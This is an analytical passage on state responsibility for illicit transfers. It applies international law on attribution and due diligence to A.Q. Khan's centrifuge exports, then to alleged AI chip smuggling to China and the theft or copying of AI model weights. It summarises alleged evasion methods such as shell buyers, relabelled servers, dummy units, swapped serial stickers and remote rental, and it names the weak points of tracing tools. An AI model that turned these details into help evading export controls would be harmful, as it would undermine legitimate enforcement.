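Pakistan's legal responsibility for Khan's exports depends more on whether he was acting as part of the state than on what officials outside KRL knew. If he was, Pakistan could be responsible even for exports that nobody above him had heard of. What those officials knew matters for determining who in Pakistan approved each transfer.

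The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the main rules in articles it completed in August 2001. The articles are not a treaty, and the Assembly only took note of them, but courts and governments treat most of the rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states even if they have signed nothing. Many of the rules come from arbitrations in the 1920s or earlier, so they already applied when the network made its first offer to Iran.

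Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Nearly all the public argument about Khan has been about attribution, but Pakistan has a stronger defence on breach.

### A director who exceeds his orders

Under Article 4, the conduct of any organ of the state counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank or function. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) includes minor officials such as mayors and police officers, and says it makes no difference whether the conduct was commercial. A government also cannot escape responsibility by declaring in its own law that a body is not an organ. KRL was almost certainly a state organ, because the government set it up and funded it to enrich uranium for weapons. Khan, as its director, would have had the same status.

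If KRL was legally separate from the government, Article 5 would apply instead. It covers bodies that are not state organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, and it attributes less of their conduct to the state. In the commission's example of a railway company with police powers, the state is responsible for how the company uses those powers but not for its ticket sales. Pakistan's lawyers could argue that selling old centrifuge parts was like selling tickets. That argument would fail if KRL was an organ, because Article 4 also covers an organ's commercial dealings.

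Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Spain explained the reason for this rule in 1898, warning that without it there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. Pakistan created this difficulty when it refused to let outsiders question Khan. Under the rule, an official act by Khan is attributable to Pakistan whether the government directed, approved, tolerated or failed to detect it.

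Much therefore depends on what counts as an official act. The leading case is Caire, in which two Mexican officers, after failing to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their status and "used means placed at their disposal on account of that status". In the Mallén case of 1927, a Texas deputy constable had attacked a Mexican consul twice. The United States was not responsible for the first attack, which was a private quarrel, but it was responsible for the second, in which the constable showed his badge and took the consul to jail.

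Khan's export of used P-1 centrifuges resembles the second attack on Mallén. Khan could get the machines out of Kahuta because he was its director and the guards reported to him. He may have acted for money, but so did the officers in Caire. Musharraf said that no government official was involved, but Khan was one. According to Kampani, Pakistani officials also said that the transfers had broken Pakistani law. That would have been a reason to prosecute Khan, but it is no defence under Article 7, which covers officials who break the rules.

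Clary's thesis, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, calls the affair "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever". Pakistan could accept that description and still be responsible, because a state is legally responsible for what its organs do even when it has lost control of them.

Pakistan's best reply is that exporting centrifuges was not part of KRL's work. The commission excludes conduct so far removed from an official's functions that it resembles a private person's, and says the test is whether the official had "apparent authority". No Pakistani official is known to have attended the Dubai meeting with the Iranians in 1987. Buyers who pay into an account under a false name also have reason to suspect that the seller is working for himself.

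This defence is reasonable for drawings that the network copied and sold in Dubai. It is much weaker for the exports to North Korea, whose engineers worked at KRL under an official contract and whose aircraft collected the machines. The commission adds that the line between official and private conduct may not matter if the conduct was so frequent that the state "knew or ought to have known" about it. After at least seven inquiries into Khan's affairs, Pakistan could hardly claim it had no reason to know.

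If Khan's account is true, the payments to Karamat matter less for Pakistan's legal responsibility than for whether the exports were state policy. The commission says in a footnote that Article 7 covers an official who takes a bribe to perform an act or conclude a transaction. An army chief who approved the release of centrifuges for cash would still have been using his office, so a third state could hold Pakistan responsible for his decision.

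### How much control makes a private seller the state's agent?

Tahir, the Tinners and the factory in Malaysia were private, and a state is not normally responsible for private conduct. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have disagreed, mostly in cases about armed groups, about how much control is required.

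In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had paid, supplied and helped to direct them. The court held it responsible for its own support, but not for all the killings and other abuses the contras committed. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

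The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999, when it heard the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes committed against Muslim civilians in 1992. Some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international. The judges held that it was, because Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb army. It had financed and equipped the army and helped to plan and supervise its operations. The tribunal did not require proof that Yugoslavia had directed each attack.

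The International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that this was genocide and that Yugoslavia had supported the Bosnian Serb army with money and weapons. But it did not attribute the genocide to the state, because Bosnia had not proved that Yugoslavia instructed the killers or had effective control of the massacre.

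Eatwell, in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, objects that the effective control test lets states that sponsor terrorism or international crimes escape direct responsibility by avoiding close control of their proxies. The court worried that a looser test would make states responsible for crimes they had not chosen. Both concerns are fair, but the strict test is especially hard to meet when the sponsoring state also holds the records.

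The choice of test probably makes no difference to whether Pakistan is responsible for the Malaysian centrifuge parts. Pakistan had paid many of the same suppliers for its own programme, but buying from a business does not amount to controlling it. Even the Yugoslavia tribunal applied the overall control test only to organised, structured groups, and required specific instructions for individuals acting alone. Tahir described a loose network without a head. Nobody has shown that a Pakistani official outside the network instructed any of its members to supply Libya.

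### Was Khan still acting for Pakistan when he sold to Libya?

Attribution could instead come through Khan himself. He made the first offer to Libya in 1984 as director of KRL, and the P-1 machines delivered in 1997 almost certainly came from Kahuta. Those sales are attributable for the same reason as the ones to Iran. He remained a government adviser after leaving KRL. The P-2 and weapon designs were state secrets he had because of his job, so a lawyer could argue, as in Caire, that he used means his position had given him.

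Pakistan could answer that Khan was only using knowledge from his job, not exercising the state's powers. His position as an adviser gave him no authority over a factory in Malaysia or a computer company in Dubai, and his customers did not need him to have any. If every use of secret knowledge counted as an official act, a government could be responsible for what a retired scientist did with that knowledge for the rest of his life. Pakistan has the better argument on the parts made abroad. The weapon design is a closer case, because it is unclear when Khan copied it and whether he was still at KRL then.

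Musharraf's pardon of Khan did not turn the exports into acts of the Pakistani state. Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility covers private conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own, and the commission requires more than verbal approval. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States. The International Court of Justice held that his decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Musharraf protected Khan from punishment but did not endorse the exports. He blamed them on Khan and said they had stopped.

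### Which obligation did the exports break?

At least some of the exports are therefore probably attributable to Pakistan, whoever approved them. It is much less clear that they were illegal under international law. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids all its members to supply enrichment equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the uranium. A member that secretly sold centrifuges would clearly have breached the treaty. The table lists the other obligations that might have applied.

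| Possible obligation | Did it bind Pakistan? | Did the exports break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreements with the IAEA | Yes, for particular facilities and materials | Probably not, because they did not cover Kahuta |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Yes, once Pakistan had joined | Probably not, because a centrifuge is equipment, not nuclear material |
| An unwritten rule against spreading nuclear weapons technology | Disputed | Yes, if the rule exists |
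| Zia's promise not to share nuclear know-how | Perhaps, depending on its terms | Probably, if it was binding |
| UN arms embargo on Libya, in force from 1992 to 1999 | Yes | Arguably, for the 1997 delivery |

The buyers' own breaches do not make Pakistan legally responsible either. Iran and Libya had promised under the treaty not to seek nuclear weapons, and Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state break international law. But the article applies only if the act would also have been unlawful for the helper, and Pakistan had never given up the right to build the bomb.

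It is hard to prove that an unwritten rule binds a country that deliberately stayed outside the treaty. Customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they believe it is the law. Most states refuse to export such technology, but they may do so because most have signed a treaty that requires it. The Marshall Islands made a similar argument about disarmament in its 2014 application to the International Court of Justice, claiming that customary law bound Pakistan even though it was outside the treaty. The court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding this question because it found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

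President Zia's secret promise might have bound Pakistan if he made it to another government and meant it as a commitment. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in private conversation. Normally only the government that received the promise would have a claim, and if that was the United States, it had its own reasons not to pursue one.

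The embargo on Libya may be the strongest basis for holding Pakistan responsible. In Resolution 748 of 1992, the Security Council ordered every state to prohibit its nationals from supplying Libya with arms or equipment for making them. The P-1 centrifuges reached Libya in 1997, while the embargo was in force. Pakistan could have argued that centrifuges are not equipment for making arms because they enrich uranium for many purposes, but no government seems to have pressed a claim under the embargo. The Council suspended the embargo in April 1999, so it did not apply to the larger deliveries that followed.

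Perkovich (2006), in *Book Review*, warns that dismissing Khan as an evil individual makes his deeds look like "peculiar sins" that reveal no flaws in the international system. The missing obligation was a serious flaw. A full confession from Khan, or even a presidential order for a sale to Iran, might have settled who was responsible without showing that Pakistan had broken a clear rule.

### What changed in 2004

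The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) on 28 April, less than three months after Khan's broadcast. The resolution forbids states to support any "non-State actor" that tries to acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its second paragraph requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such activity. Later paragraphs require secure storage, border checks and export controls, including controls on equipment that could help to make a weapon. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds Pakistan and all other UN members whether or not they consent. Pakistan, which was then on the Council, voted for it.

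The resolution does not apply to Khan's known exports, which ended before it took effect. Under Article 13 of the commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation only if it was bound by that obligation at the time of the act.

For later cases, the resolution would cover a rogue scientist much better than a rogue government. It defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A laboratory director who exports centrifuges without permission fits that definition, although his conduct may still be attributable to the state under Article 7. His government would have to show that it had laws to stop him and enforced them. But if one government lawfully orders a sale to another, neither party is a non-state actor, and the resolution's first two paragraphs do not apply.

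Resolution 1540's emphasis on private actors was deliberate. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the resolution as a measure against terrorists that became a code of conduct the five permanent members could accept. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016) still discussed the "failure to outlaw" the buying networks that governments run.

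Pakistan's export control law, which took effect on 23 September 2004, closed several gaps that Khan had used. It covers exports, re-exports and goods in transit, and technology as well as equipment. According to the text in the IAEA's *Export Control on Goods, Technologies, Material and Equipment* (2004), it applies to Pakistanis abroad and to any "person in the service of Pakistan". Unlike the earlier rules, it does not exempt defence agencies. Exporters must keep records of every transaction, while Khan had advised his colleagues to keep no papers. Khan kept his fortune, but an exporter convicted under the law forfeits all his property.

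A court can try an offence under the law only after an officer authorised by the government complains in writing, so the law works only against insiders the government wants to punish, not those whose sales it approved. The law also defines an export mainly as a shipment or transmission out of Pakistan, so a Pakistani who arranged for a Malaysian factory to supply Libya through Dubai might commit no offence unless the government's detailed rules cover such brokering. Passing on the network's drawings could still be an offence, because the law controls the re-export of Pakistani technology.

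According to the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan Notifies Revised Control Lists under the Export Control Act 2004* (2025), Pakistan revised its export control lists in October 2025 to match those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that it has not been able to join. The revision is good evidence that Pakistan takes its export rules seriously, but it does not show whether officials would enforce them against the head of a weapons laboratory.

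### Responsibility for failing to prevent

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. Under the duty of due diligence, it must take reasonable steps against harmful acts from its territory, whoever commits them. A state that breaches this duty has itself done wrong, so nobody has to prove that it controlled the people who did the harm.

The classic example is the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait too closely for anyone to have laid them without its knowledge, and it had not warned the ships. The court did not presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it let the victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because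 the state controlling the territory also controls the evidence there.

This approach would suit Khan's case, where Pakistan guarded both the laboratory and the main witness. A court could ask whether a few hundred used centrifuges were likely to leave Kahuta without any official knowing, and Pakistan's refusal to produce Khan would not block the claim. But the guards answered to Khan, so it is harder to infer that Pakistan knew about the exports than it was to infer Albania's knowledge from its watch on the strait.

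The Tehran embassy case involved both kinds of responsibility. The court found that even before Khomeini adopted the occupation, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy or end the seizure at once. In the Bosnian case, the court found that Serbia was not responsible for the genocide itself but had broken its duty to prevent it. The court said this duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then do what it reasonably can with the influence it has, even if that might not be enough.

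By that standard, Pakistan did badly on North Korea, because Musharraf left Khan in charge of KRL for about two years after the 1999 warning. The ISI's 1989 warning to the president was much vaguer, so it is harder to argue that it obliged him to stop exports to Iran.

But a failure to prevent something is unlawful only if the state had a duty to prevent it. In the Bosnian case the duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the court said it was not laying down a general rule for other treaties. The Corfu Channel judgment is broader, but it concerns acts "contrary to the rights of other States". A private sale of centrifuges to a willing government may endanger neighbouring states without violating any right they can identify, so Pakistan could admit carelessness and still deny that it broke the law.

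Governments also disagree about whether the general duty extends to new technologies. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding law. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish such a rule. States disagree partly about whether the duty should cover what a government should have known, since that could require it to monitor private networks much more closely. Countries with few technical staff also worry that others will blame them for attacks they could not detect. Pakistan would have had difficulty arguing this about Kahuta, because it was a single guarded site that the state itself had built.

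## When AI chips are diverted, what shows whether a government was behind it?

Private companies buy, resell and rent out AI chips in large numbers, so a diverted chip is much weaker evidence that a government was involved than a used centrifuge from Kahuta was in Pakistan's case. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan can often show how servers containing these chips reached China, but they have published very little about whether anyone in the Chinese government asked for them.

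Khan's exports cast suspicion on the seller's government, Pakistan, but in chip cases suspicion usually falls on the buyer's government or on a transit country that may have ignored the diversion. The seller's government in these cases, the United States, restricts the sale.

### Five ways around the controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of these chips, and manufacturers build them into servers that usually hold eight each. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send the chips to China. Until November 2026, exporters generally didn't need one for Malaysia or Singapore, so a smuggler could name a customer there and attract little attention.

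That customer may exist only on paper. In a Florida case, prosecutors say the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The Department of Justice says the people behind it exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In a Houston case, warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. The Khan network's front companies used similar tricks.

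| Route | How it works | Does it break US law? |
|---|---|---|
| False end user | The buyer names a customer in Malaysia but means to ship to China | Yes |
| Resale through a third country | A real company buys the servers and then sends them to China | Yes, if it has no licence |
| Shell company | A firm with no real business poses as the customer | Yes, if it hides an unlicensed buyer |
| Relabelled servers | Someone removes the markings before shipping | Yes, if it hides an unlicensed export |
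| Remote rental | A Chinese company uses chips abroad over the internet | Generally not before 19 November 2026; now it depends on the amount |

A Chinese company can rent chips remotely without any hardware being moved. It can send its data to a centre in Singapore, train a model there and download the result. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* describes how this rental business grew while Singaporean companies could buy chips without a licence.

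The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced AI chips in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or other listed countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, which equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Smaller rentals do not need this licence. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes how it uses them.

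A restricted chip found in China may also have been exported legally. The United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data from a congressional committee. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shanghai must therefore first check whether its export was licensed.

### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

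The most detailed evidence comes from a case involving Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. Prosecutors filed the indictment in New York on 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, who managed the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that Liaw and Chang allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million went to China. The company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before sending them on, according to Fox News.

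Super Micro's compliance team checked the servers in August 2025 and logged 2,107. Prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors also have a recording from 18 December 2025, the night before a Commerce Department inspection, of Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.

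Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its policies. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated 12 November 2026, which obliges him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. They can therefore question him about who the customers were and what they said, whereas foreign investigators were never able to question Khan.

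An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice referred to the buyers only as "Chinese customers". On that description, the case concerns company insiders and the private buyers they served. The four degrees of involvement can still apply to the company. Super Micro's failed check suggests that its compliance staff did not know of the diversion, but "undetected" is an awkward label for the company as a whole when the case involves a board member.

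In another case involving an alleged insider, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

### The case that names the Chinese government

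On 1 October 2026 American agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, mostly in 2023 and 2024. An FBI counterintelligence official said in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) that Lui "allegedly sold the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology.

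The evidence described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) is mostly about shipping and payment. A purchase order covers 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Bank records show that Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping firms in 2024. These records could prove that the stated destination was false, but none identifies the final buyer. The FBI may also have evidence that the buyer was the Chinese government, and a trial might reveal it.

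Even then, a government that bought the servers might not have organised the smuggling. A ministry could have ordered Lui to get banned chips, or a government laboratory could have bought them from a local dealer without asking how they had arrived. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and the court file did not yet list a lawyer for him.

The indictment also describes an email that one of Lui's alleged partners sent to a Malaysian government official soon after the 27 servers left for Kuala Lumpur. The email said that all 27 had gone to China. If the official did nothing, Malaysia might be said to have "tolerated" later shipments. But the email could just as well have been a reply to an official inquiry, and one official's knowledge would not show what the Malaysian government knew.

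### Megaspeed and the spy allegation

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, shows how easily people can go from suspecting a person to drawing conclusions about a state. The company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* attributes the $4.6 billion figure to Bloomberg's review of trade records.

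The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation but had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

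On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply them and will usually not get one. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) correctly notes that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. One of the seven firms reportedly belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

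The more serious allegation is that Huang herself was a Chinese intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing. The New York Times reported that American authorities had reached this conclusion, according to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*. China denies that she was a spy (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). No court has ruled on the claim, and the intelligence behind it is secret.

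If true, it would show that she had a link to the Chinese state, but not that the state told her to buy chips. Someone can pass gossip about a supplier to an intelligence service and still run a company for profit. Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba also have an obvious commercial explanation, because Alibaba wanted computing power and could lawfully rent it abroad at the time.

The United States was also slow to act. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but "commerce has the pen". *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative American site RedState, cites two unnamed sources who said Singapore held Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing servers, and got little. An outsider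 who knew only these facts might conclude that Washington had tolerated the trade, but a dispute between departments or a wish to protect the criminal investigation could also explain the delay. Foreign governments should allow for the same explanations when Beijing or Kuala Lumpur is slow to act.

### Serial numbers, inspections and registries

Each server carries a serial number, so the manufacturer's sales records can show who first bought it. The trail usually ends at the first resale unless the buyer reports who has it next. A serial number sticker is also poor proof of identity, because someone can loosen it with a hair dryer and move it to another server. An electronic identifier in the chip itself would be harder to swap, but inspectors would have to switch the machine on to read it.

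Sellers can also ask questions before they ship. In one case described by the Department of Justice, the seller found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company buying the servers was copied into emails about a compliance review. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user for 600 servers. Such checks work best against careless smugglers, since a well-run front company would have included a Thai contact in the emails.

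Inspections can be quite efficient if inspectors choose the machines themselves and test them. Suppose 5 per cent of the 2,000 servers listed at a data centre are missing or fake. A random sample of sixty from the list has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad one, because the chance that all sixty are good is about 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6 per cent. Super Micro's team would have learned more by switching on a few of the servers it was shown than by counting them all.

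A chip registry would extend the sales record by listing each chip's identifier, owner and declared location. Owners would have to report every sale or move, and inspectors could compare a random sample of chips with the entries. A company could still falsely claim to own chips it had already sold, but it would have to produce any that inspectors picked. Malaysia took a small step in this direction in November 2026, when its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Import records would help show that chips had arrived in Malaysia, but showing that they had stayed would also require exit and resale records.

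### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

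Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs some time to sign.

A 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is well over 1,000 km away. Ruling out China from Bangkok would take a reply within about 7 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 700 km, because the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is a little over 800 km from Bangkok. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

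Smugglers can delay a chip's reply to a location check, but they cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A chip in Shanghai therefore cannot appear to be in Singapore unless someone extracts its key and puts the key in a device near the server. The check is much weaker when a reply is late or never comes, because the network may be congested or the owner may keep the chip offline for security. A rule would have to set how long a chip may go without replying before an inspector visits.

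In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software based partly on such delays, and had demonstrated it privately but not released it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring some form of location check on controlled chips. The November 2026 rule relies instead on licences, records and checks on customers.

| Tool | What it can show | Main weakness | Status |
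|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and sales records | Who first bought the server | The trail breaks at an unreported resale | In use |
| Inspections | Whether real machines are on site that day | Dummies and swapped stickers | In use |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | False reports, unless inspectors sample | Malaysia announced a partial version in November 2026 |
| Timed replies | The greatest possible distance from a trusted server | Stolen keys and silent chips | Nvidia demonstrated a version in 2025; proposed in a US bill |
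| Customer checks by data centres | Who is renting the chips | Hidden ownership | In US rules since November 2026 |

None of the first four tools would detect remote rental. A chip in Kuala Lumpur that a company in Hangzhou rents all day would have a valid serial number and pass both an inspection and a timing check. Investigators would need to get the data centre's customer records and find out who owned each customer.

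### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Court cases give the most reliable numbers, but they cover only people who were caught. By November 2026, the Justice Department had counted 17 defendants across six investigations who were accused of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The Super Micro and Lui cases together involve at least $810 million. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, defendants in the Houston case, account for at least $160 million more, and both pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Hsu's figure includes attempted exports, so the amount that reached China was smaller.

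Lui's purchase order listed 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. With eight chips per server, that is roughly $35,000 a chip. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, but the real number may differ a good deal because Lui allegedly sold older A100s too.

In 2025, two organizations tried to estimate smuggling beyond the court cases. The Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is so wide because the think tank relied largely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

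At Lui's prices, 140,000 chips would cost about $5 billion. The Financial Times figure works out at about $4 billion over a full year, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. Together they mildly support an estimate of several billion dollars a year, although they cover different periods and may share some informants. Under either estimate, the number of chips would be well below the nearly 900,000 that the United States approved for Chinese companies in six months, though those may not all have been delivered.

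Large-scale chip diversion is poor evidence of a state programme. Chinese companies had good commercial reasons to pay for chips they could not buy openly, and many private orders could add up to billions of dollars without any official's help.

### Where is the chip, who bought it, and who told them to?

A headline that "China" obtained smuggled chips could mean that the chips are in China, that a Chinese company is using them, or that the government ordered them. People often confuse these claims in public debate. The tracing tools mostly help to check the first.

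| Case | Where did the servers go? | Who bought or used them? | Did a government order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | To China, prosecutors allege | "Chinese customers", through a Southeast Asian company | The FBI's public description names no government |
| Lui | To China, prosecutors allege | The Chinese government, according to an FBI official | The reported evidence does not show it |
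| Megaspeed | BIS alleges only a risk of diversion | Megaspeed bought them and rented many to Alibaba | Unproven, and the spy allegation would not settle it |

Investigators would need evidence like the letter that Iran's prime minister endorsed in March 1987, which approved buying centrifuges on the black market, to show that Beijing directed a purchase. A ministry's instruction to a trader would be enough, as would a state payment made before the trader had found any chips. A government tender asking for a banned model would be weaker evidence, because the office that wrote it might have expected a licensed supplier to fill the order. Finding the chips in a military laboratory would strongly suggest that the state used them, but the laboratory could still have bought them from a dealer.

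The label "tolerated" is harder to apply to China than it was to Pakistan. Zia's promise not to share nuclear know-how gave Pakistani officials a reason to stop Khan. But the export controls on chips are American law, so a Chinese customs officer who knowingly let a crate of servers through may have seen no duty to stop it.

Malaysia and Singapore, by contrast, say they do not want traders to use their territory to evade the controls. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven firms. Washington now has ways to press such countries without proving that they took part in the evasion. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS considers how well a country enforces its own export controls when it decides on licences. The Commerce Department has also said it will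 watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. Malaysia and Singapore could answer that until November 2026 the United States let most of these chips into their countries without a licence.

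## When an AI model is stolen or copied, what shows who did it and for whom?

A company whose AI model has been copied still has the original, so the evidence of the theft is mostly in records of who had access and what left the network. The model's owner usually holds those records and normally wants to catch the thief, whereas Pakistan held both the evidence about Khan and Khan himself. Good records can identify a thief quite reliably, but they are much weaker evidence of whom he was working for, as American prosecutors found when they tried a former Google engineer in 2026.

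### How a model spreads

The most damaging loss is the theft of a model's weights, because whoever has them can run the model without its developer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so the transfer should stand out to anyone monitoring outgoing traffic. But the logs may not show who took the weights, because an intruder who uses an employee's password is recorded as that employee, and an insider can claim that someone broke into his account.

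Weights have leaked without any government's involvement. In January 2024 an unknown user posted online a model that behaved much like one from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, and that the copy carried a watermark.

In distillation, the copier puts questions to the model through ordinary accounts and trains another model on the answers, without ever obtaining the weights. Staff who change jobs take know-how with them, which is mostly lawful and leaves little evidence beyond an employment record. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, nobody has leaked anything, although a company that builds on the published model may hide that it did so.

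| Route | What the recipient gets | Where the traces are | What usually stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an insider | The model | Access logs, file transfers, the insider's own accounts | Whom the insider was working for |
| Theft of weights by an intruder | The model | Network logs, malicious software, misused passwords | Who ran the attack |
| Distillation | Answers to train on | Customer accounts, payments, patterns in the questions | Who controlled the accounts, and whether the answers went into a model |
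| Movement of staff | Know-how | Employment records, later products | What the person remembered and what he copied |
| Open release | The model | The developer's own announcement | Who is using it now |

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The files described Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the seven categories of trade secret in the indictment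 was a set of model weights. Ding took information about the systems used to make models, which is closer to taking centrifuge drawings than a bomb.

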